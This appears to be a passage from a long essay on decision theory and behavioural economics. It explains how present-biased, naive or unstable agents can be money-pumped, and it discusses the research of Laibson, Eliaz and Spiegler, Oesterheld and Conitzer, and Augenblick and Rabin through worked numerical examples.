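Someone who maximized this utility function with 6 units to spend would choose (3, 2, 1) on day 1 and keep to that plan. An economist who saw only what the naive consumer ate would see no sign of inconsistency, although a monopolist could take 0.33 units from her. With other common utility functions, the two types consume different amounts.

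### Fees, forecasts and wasted wealth

A small trading fee restores the sure loss. Suppose each trade costs 0.1 units. The naive consumer still finds the first trade worthwhile and moves from (3, 2, 1) to (2.95, 1.475, 1.475). On day 2 she pays again to replace the remaining (1.475, 1.475) with (1.9, 0.95). She ends up with less on every day, even if the fees only cover the traders' costs and nobody profits. The sophisticated consumer foresees that she would reverse the first trade, so she doesn't make it. Yariv and Laibson (2004) likewise find in *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of their paper, that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if agents misjudge their own future behaviour.

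| Final holding, starting from (3, 2, 1) | One trader each day | Competing traders | Competing traders and a 0.1 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) | (2.95, 1.9, 0.95) |
| Sophisticated | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |

The consumer has the same preferences in all six cases. Her exposure therefore depends on how well she knows herself and on the market she trades in, as well as on what she wants.

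The assumption about known prices is hard to satisfy if everybody is naive. Gabrieli and Ghosal (2009), in *Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences*, prove that in an economy of identical naive consumers, no correctly forecast prices can make supply equal demand on every day. For example, suppose everyone has Laibson's preferences and holds (3, 2, 1), and there is no one else to trade with. On day 1, a unit for day 3 must cost two units for day 2, or people would all try to trade the same way. On day 2, after their preferences change, it must cost only one. An outsider who foresaw the fall could sell a day-3 unit on day 1 for two day-2 units, buy it back on day 2 for one of them, and keep the other. Competition would remove this profit only if enough traders could predict the consumers' choices better than the consumers could.

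Without time-separable preferences, a consumer may throw wealth away. Selden and Wei adapt a counterexample by Laibson and Yariv in which the consumer cares on day 1 only about day 3, but on day 2 maximizes

ln(x₁ + αx₂ + x₃) + x₂

with α between 0 and 1. For easy arithmetic, let α be ½, let a day-2 unit cost 1.5 and a day-3 unit cost 1, and suppose she consumes nothing on day 1. If she reaches day 2 with 2 units of wealth, she will buy 1 unit for day 2 and only 0.5 for day 3. If she reaches it with 1 unit of wealth, she will spend it all on 1 unit for day 3. So if she starts with 2 units for day 3 and is sophisticated, she will destroy one of them on day 1 to stop herself from spending on day 2. She ends up with less than she started with because she foresees her own behaviour. A naive consumer would keep both units and end up with some consumption on each of the last two days.

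Gabrieli and Ghosal construct a related case in which a sophisticated consumer would, over some range, consume less on day 3 if she carried more wealth into day 2. She is not content to hold what she has at any prices, so there is no competitive equilibrium and the theorem does not apply. Selden and Wei show that some preferences that are not time-separable also rule out Dutch books in a competitive market.

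The outcome can differ again when firms offer long contracts instead of daily trades. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, study naive consumers who sign with a single firm that knows how present-biased they are. As the contract gets longer, the waste caused by present bias shrinks towards zero. But if the firm has the bargaining power, the consumer is worse off than if she had not signed, judged by her long-run preferences (those without the present bias), and the firm earns more than it would from a consumer without present bias. If consumers can sign with several firms at once, the waste remains however long the contracts last.

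### Worse off on every day without a Dutch book

Even a competitive market with no fees and correct forecasts can harm a present-biased consumer. In Laibson's second example, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3. She can trade a unit on one day for a unit on another, and she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. Her total is 6 units before and after, so this is not a Dutch book. But by her preferences on each of the three days, she is worse off than if she had not traded.

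| Valued on | (2.5, 2, 1.5) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Day 2 | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Day 3 | 0.405 | 0 |

If she is naive, she trades on day 1 for (3, 1.5, 1.5), which she values at 1.504, and does not expect to trade again.

The sophisticated consumer makes the same exchange knowing how it will end. If she refused to trade on day 1, she would enter day 2 with (2, 1.5) and exchange it for (2.33, 1.17). She would end up with (2.5, 2.33, 1.17), which she values on day 1 at 1.417, less than the 1.445 she gets from (3, 2, 1). Since she cannot stop herself from moving consumption from day 3 to day 2, she prefers to consume more on day 1. Like the driver who accepts a certain loss because he will bet when drunk, she accepts a loss to avoid a larger one. She would keep her original holding if the market were closed on both days. If she could buy a commitment that nobody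 would later help her undo, she would trade for (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day 1 and keep it.

Present bias can also make whole markets inefficient, meaning that a different division of the same goods would make some consumers better off and none worse off. Luttmer and Mariotti show that this usually happens, even when everyone discounts in the same way and efficiency is judged only by day-1 preferences. How much a present-biased consumer wants to save on day 1 depends on what share of any extra savings she will spend on day 2. If these shares differ between consumers, market prices do not equalize their day-1 trade-offs, so the consumers miss exchanges that would have benefited them all. The main exception is when everyone has the same kind of utility function and it makes spending rise in proportion to wealth, as logarithmic utility does.

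## Selling an agent commitments, and release from them

Laibson's sophisticated consumer would pay for a contract that stopped her from trading on day 2. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, gives a more everyday example. Jan, on her way to a bar, wants to sign a binding contract that limits her to four beers, because she knows that after the fourth she will want a fifth. A seller can profit by selling Jan the contract, and if he can also sell her the fifth beer, he may be able to charge her again.

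### A lock and its key

A walker can reach the next village by a long route over the hills or by a shortcut through a gate. Both are free. In the morning she values the long route at $10 and the shortcut at $6. When she reaches the gate she will be tired, and will value the shortcut at $3 more than the long route.

She knows that she will probably give in, so without help she expects a walk worth $6. A guide offers to padlock the gate for $2. She would then have to take the long route, which is worth $10 − $2 = $8 after his fee, so she accepts. At the gate he offers to unlock it for another $2. By then the shortcut is worth $3 more to her than the long route, so she pays. She has paid $4 to take a shortcut that was free. The guide could have charged almost $4 to lock the gate and almost $3 to unlock it.

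The guide must tell her about both offers in the morning, or he would be relying on information she lacks. She can still expect to abandon her plan without expecting to buy the key, because she may be right that her preference will change but wrong about how strongly. If she thinks she will prefer the shortcut by only $1, she expects to take it when it is free but not to pay $2 for it.

| Her forecast of what she will prefer at the gate | Refusing the lock looks worth | Buying the lock looks worth | What happens |
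|---|---|---|---|
| The long route | $10 | $8 | Refuses, takes the shortcut, pays nothing |
| The shortcut, by $1 | $6 | $8 | Buys the lock and then the key, pays $4 |
| The shortcut, by $3 | $6 | $2 | Refuses, takes the shortcut, pays nothing |

At these prices the guide makes money only from the walker in the middle row. To exploit the naive walker in the top row, he has to pay her first. She expects to take the long route anyway, so she accepts $1 to let him lock the gate. When she reaches the gate, she pays $2 for the key and takes the shortcut, ending up $1 poorer.

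The pump stops working if the guide throws away the key and nobody else can open the gate. The walkers in the second and third rows will both buy the lock for $2 and take the long route, and each gains $2 by their morning preferences. A promise not to sell the key would be less reliable, because the guide can earn more at the gate by breaking the promise. The lock is also useless if a farmer is waiting at the gate with a ladder to rent.

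But Laibson warns that irreversible contracts are risky. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a storm that would make the long route worth −$20. A lock that nobody can open is then worth 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $20 − $2 = $2, so the walker does better to refuse it and take the shortcut, which is worth $6. A lock that opens only in a storm is worth 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $6 − $2 = $7.20. Like the translator's clause for dialect, it lets her respond to news but not give in to tiredness.

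### When a commitment is worth its price

Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, define an exploitative contract precisely. Let u(a) be the value that a customer places on action a when signing, compared with having no contract, and let t(a) be what the contract charges for it. The contract is exploitative if

t(a) > u(a)

for the action that the customer will really choose later. A customer who correctly predicted that action would never sign. The walker who buys both lock and key pays $4 for a shortcut that she would have taken anyway, so u is zero and the deal is exploitative. With a lock that stays shut, she pays $2 for a gain of $4.

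This definition is more lenient than the usual test for a sure loss. Even the walker with the unbreakable lock had a better plan available, which was to refuse the lock and take the long route for free. By Gustafsson's standard, she has paid for something she could have kept, like the job candidate who pays $20 to keep her own contract. But she would not have followed the better plan, and for someone deciding whether to buy, the useful comparison is with what she would actually do otherwise. The sure loss is a sign of the conflict between her morning and afternoon preferences, and refusing the lock would not remove that conflict.

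The definition also relies on the customer's preferences when signing, which Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledge is a convention among economists. A naive customer may even do better than a sophisticated one when judged by their later preferences, because the sophisticated customer has committed to something they no longer want.

### Contracts for people who misjudge themselves

In Eliaz and Spiegler's main example, a visitor to a casino wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 for it. After one game he will be willing to pay up to $5 for each of ten more. The casino offers two deals. He can pay $6 a game, or he can have the first game free and buy ten more for $49.99.

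A sophisticated visitor pays $6 a game. He knows that after the first game he will find $6 too much and stop, so the high price works as a commitment. A naive visitor expects to play only once under either deal, so he chooses the free game and then pays $49.99 for the other ten. The free game serves the same purpose as the guide's $1 gift.

Many people are somewhere in between. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a partly naive customer as one who believes with probability θ that his tastes will stay the same, when in fact they will change. If the extra games are worth nothing to the casino visitor at the outset, he expects the promotion to be worth

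θ × $6 + (1 − θ) × ($6 − $49.99)

This is positive only if θ is above 0.88, so the visitor can be exploited at these prices only if he is very sure of himself.

A seller who cannot observe a customer's naivety, θ, can offer a menu of contracts and let customers choose. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that on the most profitable menu, everyone below some level of naivety chooses the same contract, which commits them perfectly, and everyone above it chooses an exploitative one. The seller's profit rises with the customer's naivety. In one of their examples, a credit card customer values the first half of his credit limit at face value. He values the second half at 50 cents on the dollar when he signs, but will value it fully when the time comes to spend it. Suppose the limit is $1,000, lending costs the company 60 cents per dollar, and θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among customers. The company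 then offers a strict card, which costs $500 for the first $500 of spending and has a prohibitive rate after that, and a "teaser" card, which costs $400 for the first $500 and $900 for the full $1,000. Customers with θ above 0.6 take the teaser card and spend up to the limit, paying $900 for credit they valued at $750 when they signed. The company makes $300 from each of them and $200 from each customer with the strict card.

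Competition protects naive consumers much less here than in the market for daily trades. Heidhues and Koszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, model competing lenders whose borrowers have a taste for immediate gratification. Most borrowers who are not fully sophisticated get loans with cheap basic terms that require early repayment and charge large penalties for delay. They borrow too much, repay late and pay the penalties, which greatly reduces their welfare. The early repayment schedule is like the guide's cheap lock, and the penalty is like the price of the key. As evidence, Heidhues and Koszegi cite a 2007 study by Skiba and Tobacman, who found that most payday borrowers default on a loan, but only after paying a good deal to keep it going. Calibrations suggest that borrowers would delay default at such cost only if they were partly naive.

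A rival firm may not win customers by exposing such terms, as Laibson explains using a model he developed with Xavier Gabaix. Suppose a bank account costs $100 to provide. Half of all customers are naive and will run up $90 in fees, while the rest are sophisticated and can avoid the fees with $20 worth of effort. Competition pushes the opening price down to $100 − 0.5 × $90 = $55. Naive customers pay $145 in total, while the account costs sophisticated customers $75, including their effort. An honest bank would have to charge $100, so if it taught naive customers about the fees, they would do better to stay with their current bank and avoid the fees.

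In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (2017), Heidhues and Koszegi find that a firm is more willing to create waste to exploit a consumer's mistakes when it knows the consumer is naive, whether or not it has competitors. Gottlieb and Zhang show that the waste from present bias shrinks towards zero for naive consumers as contracts get longer, but not for sophisticated ones. A sophisticated consumer turns down the naive consumer's contract because he knows he would not keep to its basic terms.

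### Gym memberships and savings plans

DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At the two more expensive clubs, customers could pay a monthly fee of up to $85 until they cancelled, buy a year for the price of ten months, or pay $100 for a ten-visit pass. Members who chose a monthly contract at over $70 a month went 4.36 times a month on average in their first six months. They paid $17.27 per visit, compared with $10 per visit on the pass. Eighty percent would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, the average member on this contract spent $1,423, which was $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

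These figures do not by themselves show that the members made a mistake. A flat fee makes each additional visit free, so a present-biased person who knows she will be tempted to stay at home might pay the extra $7.27 per visit to commit herself to going. Eliaz and Spiegler note that low charges per visit help a sophisticated customer commit but exploit a naive one.

Other evidence suggests that many members were naive. Health club users whom DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed at a shopping mall expected to go 9.50 times in the following month, while members in the main study averaged 4.17 visits a month. Monthly members also waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit before cancelling, which cost them $187. A sophisticated member has no reason to keep paying for a commitment that has failed. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated member with a present bias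 of β = 0.8 who had stopped going would take at most 5.33 days on average to cancel. A naive member, who always expects to cancel soon, could take over 60 days with a β of 0.7.

Overconfidence about future efficiency would explain the findings just as well as naivety about self-control does, and pressure from sales staff could explain some of them. Some people may also like flat fees for their own sake. When the researchers asked 48 people to imagine going five times a month, 18 still preferred a $70 monthly contract to passes costing $50 in total.

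Members who started with an annual contract paid roughly what passes would have cost them. The contract committed them for longer, but it ended automatically, so they did not lose money by putting off a cancellation.

Some commitments seem to help the people who make them. Under the Save More Tomorrow plan, employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises, but can leave if they change their minds. *RES Easter School*, a set of lecture slides on behavioural economics, reports that 78 percent of employees joined in the first tests and 80 percent stayed in through their fourth pay rise. Average saving rates rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent over 40 months. Since employees chose whether to join, some of them might have saved more anyway. But nobody makes money when an employee leaves, and present bias works in the employee's favour because leaving would take effort now.

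It is less clear that people will pay much for commitment. Kocherlakota compares bonds that the owner can resell with "commitment assets", which the owner can neither resell nor borrow against. He proves that in a simple market where everyone foresees their own inconsistency, a commitment asset costs more than a bond with the same payoff. Nobody relies on both, because anyone who kept some bonds could sell them, and the commitment would have no effect.

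Kocherlakota found neither pattern in American data. Education is a commitment asset because nobody can sell it and it is hard to borrow against. If people paid extra for the commitment, its return would be low, but estimates range from 6 to 15 percent, compared with about 8 percent for shares. Retirement accounts with penalties for early withdrawal pay at least market returns, and almost everyone who has one also has a bank account or home equity to draw on. Tax breaks make the evidence from retirement accounts hard to interpret, and people with unsteady incomes have good reason to want assets they can sell. Kocherlakota concludes that these data provide little evidence against consistent preferences. But his model assumes that people are sophisticated. Naive people would not pay extra for commitment either, so we can't tell from the missing premium whether most people are consistent or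 merely think they are.

### Paying to avoid a choice

An agent whose tastes never change may also pay to escape its own later choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a case. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge each option by its effects, treating anything the choice cannot affect as fixed. In the paper's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

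Whichever box he buys therefore contains $3 with a probability of only 0.25, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He would lose nothing by buying neither. But a causal decision theorist reasons that the contents are already settled. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. He calculates that buying that box will gain him at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he realizes that it is probably empty.

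The seller could try to make this expected loss certain by letting the buyer return the box for a small fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer who foresees the return may not buy the box at all, just as the walker who foresees buying the key refuses the lock. In their version, the seller therefore charges the fee before the sale. She makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes for $0.20. The buyer predicts his own Tuesday choice as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He would have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

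Paying to cancel the sale leaves him $0.05 better off on average than he would be if he refused. The seller would even prefer him to refuse, since she would then expect to make $0.25 on Tuesday. But she is charging him to remove a danger she created, and he would have been $0.20 better off if she had stayed away. The walker, by contrast, would not have been better off without the guide who threw away the key.

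The seller does not need to know more than the buyer, because someone else can make the prediction and fill the boxes. The predictor does not need to be very accurate. With an accuracy of 0.55, the seller could use $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least ½ × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 from one of the boxes, but would lose about five cents on average, since 0.45 × $2.10 − $1 is negative.

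A defender of causal decision theory might say that people's views can differ from one day to the next. In Newcomb's problem, which inspired this case, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to one choice before the predictor examines the agent and would make the opposite choice afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this change has a reason, since the agent can no longer influence the prediction. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. They suggest that the buyer could instead follow the policy he would have chosen on Monday. This would save him the $0.20 but would not help if he faced the boxes without warning. He could also judge each box by the worst of several probability distributions, as in maxmin expected utility, and would then buy nothing.

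Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the argument works only if the buyer uses the probabilities he had before he began to deliberate. In Schwarz's preferred version of causal decision theory, an option must still look best once the buyer has decided on it, and no option here does. If he settles on the first box, he becomes confident that it is empty and that the second is full. If he settles on buying nothing, he becomes confident that both are full. He should therefore stay undecided. If the predictor cannot foresee how he will eventually decide, the buyer can expect a profit on Tuesday, so he should not pay the $0.20 on Monday.

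Oesterheld and Conitzer had already considered a similar defence, in which the buyer chooses at random. They object that the seller could leave both boxes empty if she predicts this, and that she could perfectly predict a deterministic computer program whose code she knew. Schwarz agrees that no choice is stable if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. He thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, which would remove the problem, but he also understands the view that rationality gives no answer here. On that view, a buyer who expects to choose a box should pay the $0.20. Schwarz's reply therefore protects the buyer only if the buyer is partly unpredictable or if causal decision theory can explain why he should buy nothing.

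His approach does better against an earlier example by Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button costs you $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would press it, and wins you $1 if she foresaw that you would not. You are then offered a bet that wins $0.50 if her prediction was right and loses $1.50 if it was wrong. If you press the button and take the bet, you lose $0.50 whatever she predicted. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz points out that you could decide not to press. You would then be confident that she had foreseen this and expect to win $0.50 on the bet. Pressing would look worse, so the decision is stable.

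Schwarz finds a case by J. Dmitri Gallow more puzzling, in which you pay to undo a choice you have just made. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor has put $0 in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the one before it. Suppose you have taken A. If you expect to keep it, you think A contains $0 and B $100. If you expect to swap, you think A contains −$100 and B $0. B looks $100 better in both cases, so you pay the $60. If the predictor is never wrong, you end up with an empty box and lose $60, while someone who kept their first box would have lost nothing.

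Schwarz replies that the set-up is biased against causal decision theorists. The predictor puts −$100 in the first box if she expects the agent to swap it and $0 if she expects the agent to keep it, so swappers face worse options when they decide. Causal decision theorists say much the same about Newcomb's problem. But the agent who pays $60 has the worse box only because the predictor foresaw the swap.

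## Agents whose judgements of a plan are unstable

The agent that pays $60 to swap boxes follows a rule that a predictor could write down in advance. Other agents change their minds without following any such rule. Suppose a boatbuilder is restoring a yacht for a race in September. On some mornings she puts her probability of finishing in time at 0.7 and on others at 0.5, although she has learned nothing overnight. Neither figure is absurd. Her tastes and attitude to risk stay the same, and only her judgement of the plan is unstable.

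On a hopeful morning, an agent buys a bet from a trader for $0.70. The bet pays $1 if she completes her plan in time. On a gloomy morning, she sells it back to him for $0.50. She no longer has the bet and is $0.20 poorer, and she loses another $0.20 each time her mood repeats this cycle.

### Traders who predict and traders who wait

The trader doesn't need to predict her mood. He can post two prices, selling the bet for $0.69 and buying it for $0.51. She buys when she is hopeful and sells when she is gloomy, so he makes $0.18 a cycle. His only risk is that she is still holding a bet when the race comes and has finished the yacht, which would cost him $0.31. After two full cycles he has made $0.36, which more than covers that loss.

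A trader who must fix his trades in advance does have to predict her moods. Suppose he commits to selling her a bet on Monday and buying it back on Tuesday, each time at the price she thinks fair that day. If she is gloomy on Monday and hopeful on Tuesday, he loses $0.20. If her moods on the two days are independent and each mood is equally likely, he makes nothing on average.

Hellman and Pintér (2024) show in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* that an outsider who learns nothing can be sure of profiting from trades with an agent exactly when the agent's present belief is not a weighted average of the beliefs it may hold later. Suppose the boatbuilder's probability is 0.7 today and will be either 0.5 or 0.6 tomorrow. The outsider can sell her the bet today and buy it back tomorrow at a profit in either case. If her probability will instead be either 0.5 or 0.9 tomorrow,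 today's 0.7 is the average of the two, and no fixed pair of trades in the bet guarantees him a profit.

An agent with sound judgement may also buy at $0.70 and sell at $0.50, because bad news can arrive in between. The trader can't count on bad news, though. If πₜ is the agent's probability at time t, an agent that conditionalizes satisfies

E[πₜ₊₁ | everything it knows at t] = πₜ

so its expected future belief equals its present one. This is the martingale condition, and any agent that obeys Reflection also meets it. Suppose such an agent starts at 0.7 and its probability moves in small steps until it reaches either 0.5 or 1. To keep the average at 0.7, it must reach 0.5 first with probability 0.6. A trader who sells at $0.70 and waits to buy back at $0.50 therefore gains $0.20 with probability 0.6 and loses $0.30 with probability 0.4, which comes to nothing on average.

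### Comparing movement with uncertainty

An observer who sees a belief fall from 0.7 to 0.5 often can't tell whether news or a mood caused it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that uses only the series of beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in a working paper with almost the same title, define its two quantities as

movement = the sum of (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)² over all the steps

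uncertainty reduction = π(1 − π) at the start, minus π(1 − π) at the end

The martingale condition implies that the movement in an agent's beliefs equals, on average, the reduction in its uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence it receives. An agent whose opinion moves a lot should therefore, on average, end up much more certain.

Tossing two fair coins is a simple example. The probability of two heads starts at 0.25, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

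Now suppose that the boatbuilder goes from 0.7 to 0.5 and back three times, and then finishes the yacht.

| | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Six changes of mood | 6 × 0.2² = 0.24 | 0 |
| From 0.7 to 1 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Her beliefs moved 57 percent more than the fall in her uncertainty would warrant. Before she finished the yacht, they had already moved more than a conditionalizer starting at 0.7 would expect over the whole job, and she was no more certain than on the first day.

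The excess has a direct meaning in money. For a single step, some algebra reduces movement minus uncertainty reduction to

(2πₜ − 1) × (πₜ − πₜ₊₁)

which is what a trader earns if he sells the agent 2πₜ − 1 bets at today's price and buys them back at tomorrow's. (If the number is negative, he buys first and sells later.) When the boatbuilder is at 0.7, he sells her 0.4 of a bet, and he makes $0.08 when she falls to 0.5. When she is at 0.5 he does nothing. He makes $0.24 in three cycles and loses $0.12 when she finishes the yacht, which leaves him with the $0.12 by which 0.33 exceeds 0.21. He follows this rule without forecasting anything. Against an agent that conditionalizes, the same rule earns nothing on average.

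In this formula, a step that starts from exactly 0.5 always contributes zero, so the test can't detect a mistake made from there. A short series can't prove much either, since a conditionalizer sometimes receives evidence that points one way and then the other. One of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds implies that a conditionalizer starting at 0.7 has at most a 5 percent chance of moving more than about 2.48 in total. The boatbuilder would need 62 changes of mood to move that much. The bound is conservative, and in practice Augenblick and Rabin pool many series and test whether the average excess is zero.

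### Forecasters, noise and forgetting

The 2019 working paper applies the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made between 2011 and 2014 about 291 geopolitical events. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. The excess seems to be a personal trait, because people whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average.

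Random error in each stated belief adds to movement without reducing uncertainty. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², they add 2σ² per step on average. For example, if the boatbuilder's considered opinion were always 0.6 but a coin toss each morning made the stated belief 0.5 or 0.7, σ² would be 0.01 and the excess 0.02 a day. To explain the forecasters' results, errors around a belief of 0.5 would need a standard deviation of about 0.13. Augenblick and Rabin find that implausible for slips in reporting. They add that if people's real opinions fluctuate that much, the fluctuation should count against them in the test. A trader who deals at the prices people state profits whether the errors are in their reports or in their opinions.

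People's beliefs move too much if they overreact to new evidence or give too little weight to what they already knew, and too little if they underreact or cling to their first opinion. In a simulation with evidence that was right three times out of four, agents' beliefs moved 14 percent too much when they gave earlier evidence 5 percent less weight at each step, and 144 percent too much when they gave it 25 percent less weight.

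In its extreme form, this forgetting can make an agent exploitable even when her judgements are accurate. Suppose a surveyor inspects the yacht every week and reports whether it will be ready, and each report is independently right three times out of four. The boatbuilder starts at 0.5 and then relies only on the latest report, so her probability after each report is either 0.75 or 0.25. Over many yachts she is perfectly calibrated, since she finishes on time in 75 percent of the cases where she says 0.75. But a trader can buy from her at $0.25 after a bad report and sell to her at $0.75 after a good one, and can repeat this for as long as the reports continue.

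Frequent checking may make judgements of a plan less stable, because someone who looks at the plan every hour mostly sees weak evidence and may overreact to it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets.

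### Paying to switch between equal plans

Instability can cost an agent money even if it never bets. The boatbuilder can either repair the old engine or fit a new one. The two plans are equally good, but she can't see that. Each time someone offers her the chance to switch, she forms a fresh impression of how much better the other plan is. Suppose these impressions are normally distributed with a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $1,000, and that switching costs $500.

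She switches whenever the other plan looks more than 0.5 better, which happens about 31 percent of the time. Over 20 offers she switches about 6.2 times and pays about 3.1 units, or $3,100, to end with a plan no better than the one she began with. The loss is not certain, but her chance of getting through all 20 offers without paying is below one in a thousand. An exploiter who collects the switching cost can profit by repeating the offer, without predicting anything. Charging 0.75 per switch would bring him slightly more, about 3.4 units. She loses just as much if the cost is spoiled timber that nobody collects.

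If she switches only when the other plan looks better by more than the cost plus a margin of 1, its apparent advantage has to exceed 1.5. That happens about 7 percent of the time, and her expected loss over 20 offers drops to about 0.7. She has a one-in-four chance of paying nothing.

The margin makes her miss some gains when the other plan really is better. In the table, her impression is the true improvement plus the same random error, and the expected gain is per offer, after the switching cost.

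| True improvement | Chance of switching, no margin | Chance of switching, margin of 1 | Expected gain, no margin | Expected gain, margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 7% | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 93% | 69% | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 99% | 93% | 2.48 | 2.33 |

The margin does the most harm when improvements are of moderate size, because she recognizes a very large one anyway and loses little by missing a small one. If every offer is either worthless or a true improvement of 2, the margin leaves her better off overall as long as fewer than a quarter of the offers are improvements. The margin also does less harm when an offer stays open, since she would miss an improvement of 2 three times in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

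The size of the margin need not be a guess. If the boatbuilder treats her impression as a noisy measurement, she should allow for how much plans usually differ. Suppose true differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Her best estimate of the true difference is then

impression × s² / (s² + 1)

If s is 1, she should halve her impression, so the other plan has to look 1 unit better to justify the switching cost of 0.5. If s is 0.5, she should divide her impression by five, so it has to look 2.5 units better. The margin of 1 above the cost is right when s is about 0.71. When one plan looks much better than the other, part of the difference is probably error, and the discount removes that part on average.

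Remembering earlier reviews and averaging them also helps. The average of 16 independent impressions has a standard deviation of 0.25, so an equally good plan will look more than 0.5 better than her present one only about 2 percent of the time. If she makes the same error at every review, averaging won't correct it, but her judgement also won't change between reviews, so a trader can sell her at most one pointless switch.

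People seem to discount judgements they are unsure of, though not always in a useful direction. *Cognitive uncertainty* describes how the probabilities that people state, in experiments and in surveys about share prices and inflation, are compressed towards an intermediate value. This compression makes swings smaller, but it differs from moving a new estimate towards the average of one's earlier ones, which might be far from that value.

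Competition between sellers offers little protection against noise. Laibson considers shoppers who misjudge each product by a random amount and buy whichever seems best. Sellers can then charge a markup over cost proportional to the size of the errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the markup with a million identical sellers is still about a third of what it is with ten. By contrast, the naive consumer with present bias lost nothing once enough traders competed for her.

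### How often to reconsider

The boatbuilder could also reduce her losses by reviewing her plans less often, but she might then respond late when something really changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simulated this trade-off in a simplified Tileworld, a grid on which targets appear and disappear while an agent tries to reach them. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time on planning that made no difference. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept heading for targets that had gone. Performance also depended on how much information the agents had and how reliably their actions worked.

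In those simulations, reconsidering took time. An agent with unstable judgement also loses value by reviewing her plan, because every review is another chance to switch for no reason. The boatbuilder without a margin loses an average of 0.154 units per review this way. Suppose that real improvements also turn up, each worth 0.3 units a day once she adopts it, and that she always spots them at her next review. The table adds the losses from pointless switches to the losses from adopting improvements late.

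| Time between reviews | Daily loss, one improvement every 100 days | Daily loss, one improvement every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 3 days | 0.054 | 0.081 |
| 10 days | 0.029 | 0.150 |
| 30 days | 0.049 | 0.440 |

The boatbuilder does best by reviewing her plan about every ten days in the slow world and about every three days in the fast one. This agrees with the pattern Kinny and Georgeff found, although here frequent review is harmful because of her own errors. Her case also shows why an agent shouldn't reconsider whenever that would change its plan. That rule works if changes of plan are usually improvements, but the boatbuilder's reviews often change her plan when neither option is better.

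A schedule for reviewing her plan protects an agent only if she keeps to it. If she also reviews the plan whenever a trader makes her an offer, the trader decides how often she reconsiders.

### Beliefs that change through thinking alone

Some changes of mind without new evidence are improvements rather than noise. The translator who redid her sum after chapter ten had a better estimate than before, and mathematicians become surer of a conjecture as they work on it. The statistician I. J. Good called such time-limited estimates "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that they can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying those laws itself takes computation.

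*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the laws of probability must then be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

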